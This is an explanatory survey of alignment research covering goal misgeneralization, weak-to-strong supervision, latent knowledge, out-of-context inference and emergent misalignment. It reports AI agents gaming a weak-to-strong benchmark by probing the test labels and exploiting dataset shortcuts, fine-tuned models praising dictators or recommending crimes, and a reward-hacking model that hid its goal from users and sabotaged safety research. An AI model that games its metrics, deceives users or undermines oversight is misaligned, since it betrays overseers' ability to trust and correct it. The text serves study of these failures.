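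### Asking in the right place

In *active learning*, the learner chooses examples for a person to label, usually those for which its predictions are least certain. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can fail when a classifier has learned a correlated feature. A classifier that relies on backgrounds may wrongly classify a duck on a lawn as a landbird with high confidence, so it won't select that photograph for labeling.

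One proposed method instead chooses which photographs to label by their source, such as the country where they were taken. It averages the classifier's uncertainty over all the photographs from each source, then requests labels for photographs from the sources with the highest averages. This improved accuracy on the worst-performing group compared with traditional active learning. The method can help only if some sources contain more of the unusual combinations than others.

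An agent can also ask for help while it is in use. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this by repeating the CoinRun experiment. Whenever the agent asked, an expert chose its next move. The expert was another agent that had trained with the coin in random places.

The researchers first had the agent ask when it was uncertain which move to make. With each of the five measures of uncertainty they tried, the agent did better than when it never asked, even when requests were rare, and no measure was significantly better than the others. But the agent usually asked only after reaching the far wall, and rarely when it passed the coin.

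They then used a program that detects unusual observations. It did barely better than the measures of uncertainty when applied to the raw images. It did clearly better with the agent's internal representation of the scene, but only about as well as asking at random. Random requests probably worked well because many came early in the level, before the agent had passed the coin.

To see how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two programs directly on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. Both did far better than all the other methods. The program given the raw image asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program given only the agent's internal representation asked in 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was.

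Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent probably didn't represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, but this conclusion would explain why the agent's uncertainty was such a poor guide. An agent that had kept both "get the coin" and "go to the right" as hypotheses could ask for help as soon as the two implied different moves.

### What each method requires

| Method | What the developer needs | What a person must provide | A likely cause of failure |
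|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-based training | A way to generate distinguishing levels | A reward that is correct in those levels | Underestimated regret |
| Several hypotheses | Unlabelled distinguishing examples and a rough idea of how common they are | A few labels, or a choice between hypotheses | No hypothesis matches the intended goal |
| Labelling by source | Unlabelled examples and a record of where they came from | Labels for the chosen examples | All sources have the same misleading correlation |
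| Asking during use | A way to recognize unfamiliar situations in time | The right action whenever the agent asks | The agent asks too late |

For the delivery robot, the choice of method depends on what the engineer has. If the simulator can generate paved streets and the reward function scores pavement correctly, regret-based training should find the streets that matter. If there are only unlabelled recordings of streets, the robot can learn both "stay on dirt" and "keep off the grass" and let the engineer choose. If the engineer has neither, the robot has to stop and ask when it reaches the pavement, which it can do only if it notices the change. All of these methods rely on someone who knows whether the robot should use the pavement.

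## Learning from a supervisor weaker than the learner

Sometimes nobody available can label the data reliably. A trainee who labels photographs of terrain might mistake wet mud for asphalt and mark it safe, and a strong learner can reproduce that mistake. But a network that has already learned a lot about surfaces could infer that the labels were meant to separate safe ground from unsafe ground, and then separate them more accurately than the trainee did.

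Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, examine this choice with a thought experiment. An AI protects a diamond in a vault, using plans too complicated for people to follow. One part of it predicts what the camera will show. Another part, the *reporter*, answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on simple cases in which they are sure of the answer. Training could produce either of these:

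- A *direct translator* takes what the predictor has worked out about the room and puts it into terms that people use.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the video.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training a model to report what it has worked out, including facts that people can't check. In one example, people train a model to say whether a diamond is still in place, and they judge its answers by looking through a camera. The model could learn to be a direct translator, which reports what it has worked out, or a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the camera would believe. Both give the same answers in the simple cases. But if a later plan replaces the diamond with a fake that looks right on camera, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

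Predicting the human answer is a correlated goal, in the sense used earlier. If every label were correct, the direct translator and the human simulator would fit the training data equally well, but mistakes in the labels make training favour the human simulator. For example, if people answer 10 of 1,000 training questions wrongly, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches 990.

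### Measuring how much a student recovers

Nobody can yet run this experiment with people supervising a model that far exceeds them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed a substitute, in which a small model supervises a large one. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned the large model, the *student*, on those labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do. The *performance gap recovered* is

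PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, the PGR is 10/20 = 0.5. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. Students almost always did better than their supervisors, but the results varied widely between tasks.

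| Task | PGR from training on the weak labels | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and sometimes above 0.4 when the models were closer in size | Several small steps |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Further training on text without labels |

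The small steps used in chess are called *bootstrapping*. A small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for the next. Bootstrapping made little difference on the language benchmarks and none on the chatbot comparisons.

The *confidence loss* lets the student disagree with its supervisor. Instead of training towards the weak label alone, the student trains towards a mixture,

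(1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer,

with its own answer rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 0.7 probability of being true and the student gives it 0.2. With α = 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35. Training still raises the student's probability, but by less than a target of 0.7 would, and the student can go on judging the statement false. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small, perhaps because the loss protects the student's own mistakes as well.

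The students copied some of their supervisors' errors. On the chatbot comparisons, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 0.05 there and 0.15 on the language benchmarks, but finding that point required correct labels. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn those errors.

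### When a student surpasses its teacher

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) propose that a student corrects its teacher's mistakes if it can't reproduce them without making others.

One example of a weak teacher is a crude rule for labeling film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and leaves the rest unlabeled. A student that only counts words can reproduce the rule exactly, and if it does, it learns nothing else. Reproducing the rule is harder for a student that works from a numerical summary of each review's meaning. If the teacher labels "a horrible disease, movingly portrayed" as negative but labels similar reviews correctly, the student would have to treat near-paraphrases differently to copy the mistake.

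Let α be the share of one class, such as negative reviews, that the teacher labels wrongly. Let c measure how well correct labels surround the mistakes. Roughly, any large enough set of correctly labelled reviews, making up a share s of them, must have paraphrases among more than a share cs of the mislabelled ones. If the student always gives paraphrases the same answer and fits the weak labels reasonably well, then

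student's true error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 3c/2).

If α = 0.1, c = 0.8 and the student disagrees with 10% of the weak labels, the student's true error is at most 0.1 + 0.1 × (1 − 1.2) = 0.08, which is lower than the teacher's error of 0.1. A student that copied every label would have the teacher's error, but the formula would put it below zero. This is a contradiction, so no student that treats paraphrases alike can copy every label.

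In their test on real reviews, the rule mislabelled 11% of the negative reviews it covered, and the student got at most 4% of them wrong in five runs. Among positive reviews, where c was lower, the rule mislabelled 33% and the student got up to 35% wrong.

The theory also shows why treating a weak model's errors as random noise is misleading. If the errors were random, similar photographs would get a mixture of labels, and the student could follow the majority. But the trainee marks every photograph of wet mud as safe, and those photographs resemble one another more than they resemble anything the trainee labels correctly, so a student can easily learn the mistake.

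A student can also learn features that its teacher cannot. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies examples that contain an easy clue, a hard clue or both. The teacher can learn only the easy clue, so it guesses when an example contains only the hard one. But it correctly labels examples that contain both, and the student can learn the hard clue from those.

In their simulation, 30% of examples had only the hard clue, and the teacher was right 85.1% of the time, about what we would expect if it guessed on those examples. With 75 training examples, the student memorized them and did no better than the teacher. With 2,000, it did better than the teacher. With 20,000, it became almost perfect early in training and then got worse as it began to fit the teacher's wrong labels, so stopping early was still necessary with more data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong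 Generalization* (2025) also warns against training too long, and finds that the student's success depends on how accurate the teacher is and how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

### Automated research on the problem

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a study in which AI agents searched for better ways to train the student. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, which has half a billion parameters, to supervise Qwen3-4B-Base, which has four billion. The main task was to judge which of two chat responses was better. The training data came from two human preference datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the test data included two other benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. The other two tasks were checking answers to mathematics problems and checking code.

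Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods:

- training on all the weak labels;
- training on only the confident ones;
- drawing out the student's own answers without labels;
- training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor.

The best PGR on the chat task was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing methods, running experiments and sharing results, and reached 0.97. The work took 800 agent-hours in total and cost about $18,000. Giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction helped. Without this, they soon converged on similar ideas.

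One method, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the student's activations for a direction that consistently separates the better response from the worse one, whichever comes first. Which end of the direction means "better" is initially unknown, so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the weak labels. It then trains the student mainly on examples where the weak label and the direction agree, and adjusts it to give confident answers that don't depend on the order of the responses. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from information already in the student.

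The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which makes 0.97 hard to interpret. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set in effect became a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. Results on other tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter twice the human-tuned result. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, where its own initial answers were poor. The researchers changed only the methods' settings for each task.

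The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so they could ignore the supervisor.
- In code, they grouped solutions by which model had probably written them, and learned which groups were more often correct. They also simply ran the code on tests.
- They tried many random seeds and kept the best.
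- They changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label.

Nobody on the team had predicted these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries, but the dataset shortcuts would have been easy to miss because they also worked on the test data chosen to differ from the training data. PGR, the agents' proxy reward, did not require the student to learn from its supervisor.

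### Correcting the labels with a noisy channel

Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the supervisor as a *noisy channel* that takes in the true label and outputs a label that may be wrong. This is an observation model for a supervisor instead of a demonstrator, and Bayes' rule gives the probability that each possible label is the true one.

Suppose the strong model thinks a statement has a 0.2 probability of being true. The supervisor says "yes" to 80% of true statements and 40% of false ones. After a "yes", the probability that the statement is true is

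(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.16 / 0.48 = 1/3.

The student therefore trains towards 1/3 where ordinary training would have used 1. After a "no", the probability falls to 0.04/0.52, or about 0.08.

The learner has no correct labels from which to count the supervisor's errors, but it can estimate them from how often the supervisor says "yes" to different statements. Let a be the rate for true statements and b the rate for false ones. If the supervisor says "yes" to 48% of statements to which the strong model gives a probability of 0.2, and 68% of those to which it gives 0.7, then

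0.2a + 0.8b = 0.48 and 0.7a + 0.3b = 0.68.

The only solution is a = 0.8 and b = 0.4. This works if the strong model's probabilities are right on average and the supervisor's error rates are the same in both groups. With only one group, many pairs would fit, including a = b = 0.48, which would make the supervisor's answers worthless.

The agents' version lets the error rates vary between examples. It proceeds in four steps:

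1. Ask the strong model for its preference several times, with different wordings and with the two responses in both orders.
2. Estimate the supervisor's error rates from its confidence, the strength and stability of the strong model's preference, and whether the two agree.
3. Combine these rates with the strong model's preference to calculate a probability for each label.
4. Train the student on those probabilities, use its predictions to improve the estimates, and repeat.

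Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They found that the model's initial preferences between responses were too weak to correct the labels. For example, if the strong model gives every statement a probability of 0.5, a "yes" label raises it to 0.8/1.2 = 0.67 and a "no" lowers it to 0.25, so the method never overturns a label. The researchers had asked the model only for a one-letter choice between A and B, and they suspect that letting it reason first might reveal stronger preferences.

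The full report identifies the tested method as the noisy-channel method, which had a PGR of 0.78, although The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes the result as a failure of the winning method and Anthropic's summary calls the tested method the most effective one. The test suggests that gains on small models may not carry over to large ones, but it provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97.

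### Choosing which labels to use

A simpler response to unreliable labels is to avoid using them. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train the strong model to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the model trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

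The table shows the PGR when a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters supervised one with 14 billion.

| Questions | All weak labels | Confidence loss | Selective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| CosmosQA (commonsense reading) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

With the much weaker GPT-2 as supervisor, selective training scored 0.65, 0.15 and 0.35. With the same supervisor, the confidence loss made the student worse than GPT-2 on BoolQ, with a PGR of −0.11. Selective training's advantage isn't always large, though, as another loss function reached 0.40 on BoolQ with the stronger supervisor.

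Selective training needs some correct labels, which here came from a different set of science questions called ARC. Using ARC for extra training, but not to choose labels, gave only 0.64, 0.33 and 0.30, so choosing labels does seem to help. But when a model had learned from ARC to predict which questions it would answer correctly, its predictions for mathematics problems were slightly worse than guessing.

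*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) instead assesses what the supervisor knows. A small network uses the supervisor's internal activations at the end of an answer to estimate whether the answer is correct, and the student trains only on the answers with the highest estimates. The network learns from questions with known answers, such as those in one multiple-choice benchmark, and then filters the supervisor's answers to other questions.

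The results look better than those for selective training, but the measure is different. Here, *recovery* is the student's improvement divided by the improvement it would get from correct labels, with both measured from the student's performance before this training rather than the supervisor's.

| Task and student | Before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels | Recovery with trusted labels |
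|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% | 101% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% | 91% |
| Chess, Qwen3-14B | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% | 110% |
| Chess, OLMo2-13B | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% | 76% |

In the first row, the supervisor scored 52.6%, so the formula for PGR would give the student (79.4 − 52.6)/(87.0 − 52.6) = 0.78 before any training. Recovery doesn't credit the method for this. It also shows that random weak labels already produced much of the improvement. In mathematics, where the supervisor solved only about 4% of the problems, the filter added 0.6 points.

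The advantage of weak labels over correct ones at chess came mostly from which puzzles the student studied. The comparison used equal numbers of puzzles, but the filter chose different ones. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the filter's puzzles and substituted the official answers, the student scored 43.6%. A few of the supervisor's supposedly wrong moves were also better than the official answers. Repeating the process through a chain of successively larger models raised the final score to 48.2%.

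Trust functions worked less well when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Both methods therefore suit a developer who has correct answers to similar questions, and help less when the questions are so difficult that nobody can correctly answer any like them.

### Are small models good stand-ins for people?

People's mistakes may be easier to learn than a small model's, because a capable language model has been trained on a great deal of text about how people think, including their misconceptions. Burns and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They add that their student models were trained on text by people who could do the tasks well, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to elicit. A model with abilities beyond any human's would not have had such examples in its training data.

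Systematic mistakes would also undermine the noisy-channel method. Suppose a person ordinarily says "yes" to 80% of true statements and 40% of false ones, but when someone has tampered with the camera, the person says "yes" to 80% of true statements and every false one. If the strong model initially gives a statement a 0.5 probability of being true, the ordinary error rates raise that to 0.67 after a "yes". The correct probability in the tampering cases is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, so the student would learn the wrong answer with some confidence.

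Burns and colleagues reply that the experiment is a starting point for researchers to improve. It takes few resources, works with any pair of models and any task, and can use mistakes other than those a small model naturally makes. In early tests with artificial errors, students surpassed their supervisors by more when the errors were harder to imitate, but the confidence loss could help even when the errors were easy to imitate. Burns and colleagues also suggest using labels from people with less knowledge, such as schoolchildren.

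This is a good defence of the experiment as a way to compare methods, but it doesn't justify using a PGR from two language models to forecast how well people could supervise a much stronger one, since the result depends so heavily on the kind of error. The chatbot comparisons are also limited because their "correct" labels are people's own preferences. A student with a PGR of 1 would match a model trained to predict what people prefer. If people had preferred a persuasive wrong answer, the student would score well by preferring it too.

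## What language models infer from data that never states it

A strong student can improve on its supervisor's labels because it already knows something about the task. Language models bring this kind of knowledge to all their training and can use it to infer facts that no training document states. They might infer the intended objective even if nobody wrote it down, but they might also settle on a different one.

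Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, call this ability *inductive out-of-context reasoning*. A latent variable, such as the identity of a city, shapes a large set of training documents, each containing only a little evidence about it. The researchers fine-tune a model on the documents and then ask it questions that it can answer only if it has worked out the variable. The prompt contains none of the documents, and the model must answer without writing out any reasoning.

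### Finding a city from its distances

In one task, the researchers called Paris "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 on its distance and compass direction from known cities.

Suppose the first document gives City 50337's distance from Sydney, about 17,000 km. The city could then be anywhere on a circle around Sydney. Its distance from Santiago, about 11,700 km, adds a second circle, which crosses the first at Paris and at a point in the Atlantic west of Scotland. Kinshasa is about 6,000 km from Paris but 7,300 km from the point in the Atlantic, so the distance from Kinshasa shows that the city is Paris. A third city would fail to distinguish the two points only if it lay on the same great circle as Sydney and Santiago, because it would then be equally far from both points.

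The documents don't say where Sydney is, so the model has to know that already. Background knowledge can also replace evidence. For example, knowing that City 50337 is a city is enough to rule out the Atlantic after two documents. But the researchers added random errors of up to 200 km to the distances, so each distance placed the city within a band instead of on a circle, and the model needed more than three distances.

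They hid five cities this way, with about 5,000 documents for each, and used no known city within 2,000 km of the hidden one. The fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time on average. When asked to choose a local food from five options, four of them from nearby countries, the models gave the right answer a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing.

Two features of the setup made the task easier for the models. Every prompt said that the codes stood for real cities, which narrowed the possible answers, and the hidden cities were all famous. When the researchers tried Ankara instead, the models answered Istanbul, even after training on distances from other places in Turkey. In Bayesian terms, their prior for famous cities was strong enough to outweigh the evidence.

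### Coins, functions and hidden variables

| Task | What one document contains | What the model has to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | One flip of a named coin | The coin's bias | Usually right about the direction of the bias, weak on its size |
| Functions | One input and output of a function with a meaningless name | The function | Correct definitions for most of the simple functions |
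| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs, with no function named | Which two of five functions produced the data | Better than the baseline, but poor |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden variables, each 0 or 1, is odd or even | Each variable's value | 80% average probability for the correct value |

The parity task shows most clearly why a model has to combine documents. If X1 + X2 + X3 is odd and X2 + X3 is even, then X1 must be 1, but neither fact alone determines X1.

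In the coin task, some models trained on coins that landed on one side 70% of the time and others on coins that did so 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. When asked which figure was right, all the models preferred 80%, but those trained on 80% coins preferred it more strongly. The researchers could correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models by the strength of this preference. The models also exaggerated the bias, predicting heads more than 90% of the time after training on a coin that landed heads 80% of the time.

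On the function task, GPT-3.5 correctly defined x − 1 about 65% of the time and did well on x + 883, but it showed no sign of being able to define x + 5, often answering x + 2 or x + 3. It also did poorly on functions that combine multiplication and addition, such as 3x + 2.

A name such as "City 50337" indicates that there is something to identify and may give a model a place to store what it learns. The mixture task had no such name, and the models still did better than the baseline, though not by enough to be useful.

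The researchers then put up to 200 of the documents in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on all five tasks, and no better than the baseline on the cities, coins and parity tasks. The comparison favours fine-tuning, which used thousands of relevant documents, and the researchers did not try to find better prompts. But the result suggests that the fine-tuned models had inferred the answers during training. If they had recalled a few documents when asked and worked out the answer then, the model with the documents in its prompt should have been able to do the same.

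GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both. Both models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current models can infer.

Later work on small models suggests that the form of the evidence matters as much as its logical content. In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) added new symbols to two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and trained only the models' representations of these symbols. The training questions stated just enough to determine an order, such as a < b and b < c. On questions about what followed from these, both models averaged 45%, which the researchers call inconclusive. With additional examples, including false statements, the averages rose to 65% and 60%. The models were more accurate about symbols further apart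 in the order, although linking those takes more steps of logic, so their representations probably placed the symbols on something like a scale.

### Matching behaviour to a description

A model can also use a general description from its training data to explain examples it sees later. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots, without any examples of their replies. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then gave the model a conversation in which it appeared to have answered in one of these styles, and asked it for its name.

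After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when it had seen no replies. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and the smaller GPT-4o mini identified none of them. This is limited evidence, because GPT-4o identified only one chatbot of the three and already used that chatbot's name often.

In a second experiment, more relevant to training, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven stages on replies in which a growing share of words began with vowels. A model that had first learned the descriptions reached 50% after four stages, while a model that had not learned them needed all seven. The examples never mentioned Axolotl. If this result holds more widely, text describing a goal could make it easier to instil through later training, even if the text contains no demonstrations of it.

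Models can sometimes describe behaviour that they have learned only from examples. Imran and colleagues cite *Tell me about yourself*, a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, as evidence. In Imran and colleagues' own experiment, as GPT-4o's tendency to use words beginning with vowels grew stronger, its reports of doing so became more common for two stages and then generally declined. The researchers suggest that further training may have made the model forget the descriptions. In this experiment, the lack of a self-report was not evidence that the model had failed to learn the behaviour.

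### Harmless facts that identify a dictator

The same ability can lead a model to infer something a developer would never have chosen. Owain Evans, who worked on *Connecting the Dots*, described an example in an interview with Qureshi (2026). His team fine-tuned a GPT model on 90 harmless personal facts, such as a favourite soup and a taste for Wagner, that were all true of Adolf Hitler. The data never mentioned his name or politics. Afterwards, the model gave its name as Adolf Hitler, correctly named his mother, and talked about expanding Germany's territory.

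Like the circles around Sydney and Santiago, these facts narrow the possibilities when combined. If each is true of one person in ten, and they are independent, ten of them are enough to pick out one person in ten billion. A filter that checks training examples individually would flag none of them. The team obtained a similar effect with early US presidents, who appear much less often in training text.

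### Emergent misalignment

In the Hitler experiment, the researchers chose the facts to point to a particular person. Betley and colleagues had found a similar effect by accident in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python requests whose answers contained security flaws. The model became harmful in conversations unrelated to code, and in some cases praised dictators or recommended crimes. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

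The fine-tuned model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes, so it hasn't simply lost its safeguards.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Training on correct answers in the same subjects had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

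Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the user asked for the insecure code for a security course. The code was almost the same, but most of the broad misalignment disappeared.

We can explain this with an observation model. Suppose a language model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the answers come from a helpful author rather than a malicious one. A helpful author leaves an undisclosed security flaw in 1% of answers, and a malicious one in 50%. After one flawed answer, the odds are 99 × 0.01 to 1 × 0.5, or about 2 to 1 in favour of a helpful author. After two flawed answers, the odds are about 25 to 1 in favour of a malicious author. But if the user asks for flawed code to use in a course, either author would provide it, so the odds stay at 99 to 1.

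This leaves out a third possible author, one who is malicious about code and helpful about everything else. That author would have written the same answers as the generally malicious one, so the training data fits both equally well, and which one the model infers depends on its prior. Evans suggests that such a selectively malicious author would hardly ever appear in the model's pretraining text, which makes general malice the more probable explanation.

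### Has the model inferred a character?

Nobody has shown that a network does this calculation, but several experiments support the idea that fine-tuning changes the character a model plays. Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many separate features, to find the features that became more active after training on bad advice. One was associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better. The researchers also trained reasoning models by rewarding bad answers, and some of these models mentioned in their written reasoning that they were adopting a "bad boy" persona. A reward is only a number, so it contains much less information than a set of example answers. Rewarding bad answers still caused broad misalignment, which suggests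 the model already had something like the character available.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and searched a million web documents for text that activated them. They found many stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that restoring some of the features that bad advice had weakened can realign a model.

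Nadaf looked for the character before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave a 14-billion-parameter model identical passages, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one, and recorded how its activations differed. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing this pattern from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. However, removing the speaker pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the result doesn't show that the misalignment is separable from that behaviour. Nadaf also didn't reproduce the original control result. In his runs, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%.

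### Other explanations

Broad misalignment may be easier to learn than narrow misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to be misaligned in only one subject, but they had to add a penalty for changing its other behaviour. The broadly misaligned version fitted the training data better and was more robust to small changes in the network.

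Training a model to give bad answers in one subject can make it misaligned in others. One possible reason is that a narrowly misaligned model has to recognize when to misbehave. Suppose it gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9 when it recognizes a medical question, but only 0.001 for the 5% of medical questions that it misses. Its average loss is −0.95 log 0.9 − 0.05 log 0.001, or about 0.45. A generally misaligned model that gives every bad answer a probability of 0.8 has a loss of only 0.22. *flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment*, a forum post, tested this idea by adding obvious hints that marked the training subject. Misalignment elsewhere fell, as the idea predicts, but the models still gave bad answers in that subject.

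This explanation is compatible with an inferred character, since a familiar character might be the easiest thing to learn. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue more directly against a general change of character. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close each test question was to the training data in the model's activations. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. The correlation used averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so predictions for individual questions would be less accurate. When they instead told a model to act evil, harmfulness showed no consistent relationship with distance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations before fine-tuning could predict how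 well aligned the answers were afterwards.

Superficial features of the data and the questions matter too. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the misalignment rate fell by about half on average. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could change the answers' harmfulness score by more than 50 points out of 100. An explanation based only on what the text implies about its author wouldn't predict these effects. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data. Models seemed to recover quickly when trained on good answers, but this effect largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for answer length.

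These findings are evidence against a complete and permanent change of character, but they could still fit a character that appears only in some contexts. Evans's team trained a model on recipes in which only the seafood dishes contained poison. The model suggested freelancing when someone asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question mentioned the maritime industry. Seafood and theft at sea have little in common except the setting, so the question's similarity to the training data and a more general idea of bad behaviour probably both played a part.

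### What the model wants

The city and function experiments show that a model can extract a latent variable from scattered evidence and use it in new ways, but not that it would act on an inferred objective. A model could work out from thousands of delivery records that a company wants to keep its robots off the grass, and answer questions about this correctly, yet ignore that preference when it plans a route.

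Emergent misalignment changes what models do, but it is unclear why. A model that recommends robbing a bank may be playing a villain, or it may have learned a loose association between questions and harmful answers. Evans currently guesses that most of the sophisticated goal-directed behaviour in language models comes from the characters they play rather than from a hidden agent. He thinks reward hacking may be an exception, because a model could have a drive to maximize its training reward that isn't fully part of its character.

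Evans gives the example of a model that Anthropic trained in a setting where it learned to cheat on coding tasks. When asked about its goals, the model wrote in its private reasoning that it really wanted as much reward as possible, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful. It also tried to sabotage safety research when Anthropic used it on real code. Wang and colleagues found more deception and sabotage of oversight after reward hacking on real coding tasks, but no broad misalignment. Evans regards written reasoning as useful evidence for now, though models don't always reveal their plans in it. Even an open admission is hard to interpret, because a model trained on many stories about deceptive AI could write the same words while imitating a character from them.

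## Steering which value a language model takes from its examples

Even flawless demonstrations usually fit more than one value. Training examples in which a chatbot refuses to read a customer's private messages fit both respect for privacy and obedience to company policy. These values lead to different behaviour only if the company's policy allows reading the messages. Which value a model learns depends partly on its biases before it is trained on the examples, so a developer can try to change those biases. The developer can also reward good behaviour in cases where the values conflict, give the model another explanation for bad examples, or limit how much training changes the model.

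### Explaining the examples in advance

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, a project from Anthropic and its fellows programme, add a stage between pretraining on general text and fine-tuning on demonstrations. The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Write a *Model Spec*, which describes how the model should behave and why.
2. Generate a varied collection of documents that discuss the spec.
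3. Train the model on these documents as ordinary text.
4. Fine-tune it on conversations in which an assistant behaves as the spec recommends.

The researchers first tried this on preferences about cheese. The demonstrations stated preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, that could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just a taste in cheese. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by American culture. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on identical cheese conversations. The copy trained on the affordability spec then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

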